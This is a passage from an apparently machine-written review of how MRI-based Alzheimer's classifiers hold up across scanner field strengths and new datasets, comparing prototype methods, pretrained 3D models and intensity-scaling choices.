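| Fully trainable, MRI only | 0.881 | 0.800 | 33% | 9% |
| Fully trainable, all prototypes | 0.893 | 0.816 | 18% | 4% |

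Using the clinical scores nearly halved the false positives at 1.5 tesla without changing the AUC much. We would expect this if the network had been raising its output for every 1.5-tesla scan by a similar amount and then stopped. But part of the improvement comes from the classifier becoming stricter, since the share of Alzheimer's patients it detected fell from 63% to 56%.

A uniform rise in scores doesn't affect the AUC, so it can't explain the low AUC at 1.5 tesla. Noisier images are a more likely reason. Training the whole network raised the overall AUC more than all the prototypes did.

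The handwriting data came from people who were not in ADNI, yet adding it to the other prototypes raised the AUC from 0.851 to 0.868. Bhat and colleagues attribute the gain to the way the disease separates the two groups in the handwriting data. But any two well-separated targets might work equally well, and a control with arbitrary vectors could test this. The held-out people also came from ADNI, so the experiment measures robustness to changes in field strength within one study, not robustness at a new hospital.

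### More varied training data

More varied training data helped most consistently. Mårtensson and colleagues' network improved when they replaced some research scans with routine clinical ones. In Luu and Tuchinov's comparison, 3DINO and SAM-Med3D, both trained on scans of many organs, beat an untrained network on all ten new datasets that contained several scan types. 3DINO scored 0.72, but the same architecture with random weights scored 0.50, so the architecture doesn't explain 3DINO's result.

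Adding artificial variety to the pretraining images was less successful. BrainFM's pretraining included synthetic changes in contrast, resolution and brightness, but its score of 0.55 was not significantly better than the untrained network's 0.49. The comparison included only two broadly pretrained models, so it's hard to say which feature of their training data mattered.

Intensity scaling had a large effect on accuracy. MedicalNet, a network pretrained on CT and MRI, normally receives scans scaled to a standard mean and spread. When Luu and Tuchinov mapped the darkest and brightest voxels to fixed values, ignoring the most extreme 0.05% at each end, its accuracy on new datasets rose from 0.44 to 0.60. Giving 3DINO scans with the standard mean and spread lowered its accuracy from 0.72 to 0.62. For MedicalNet, this small change in preprocessing helped far more than any of the four methods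 for removing the dataset signal.
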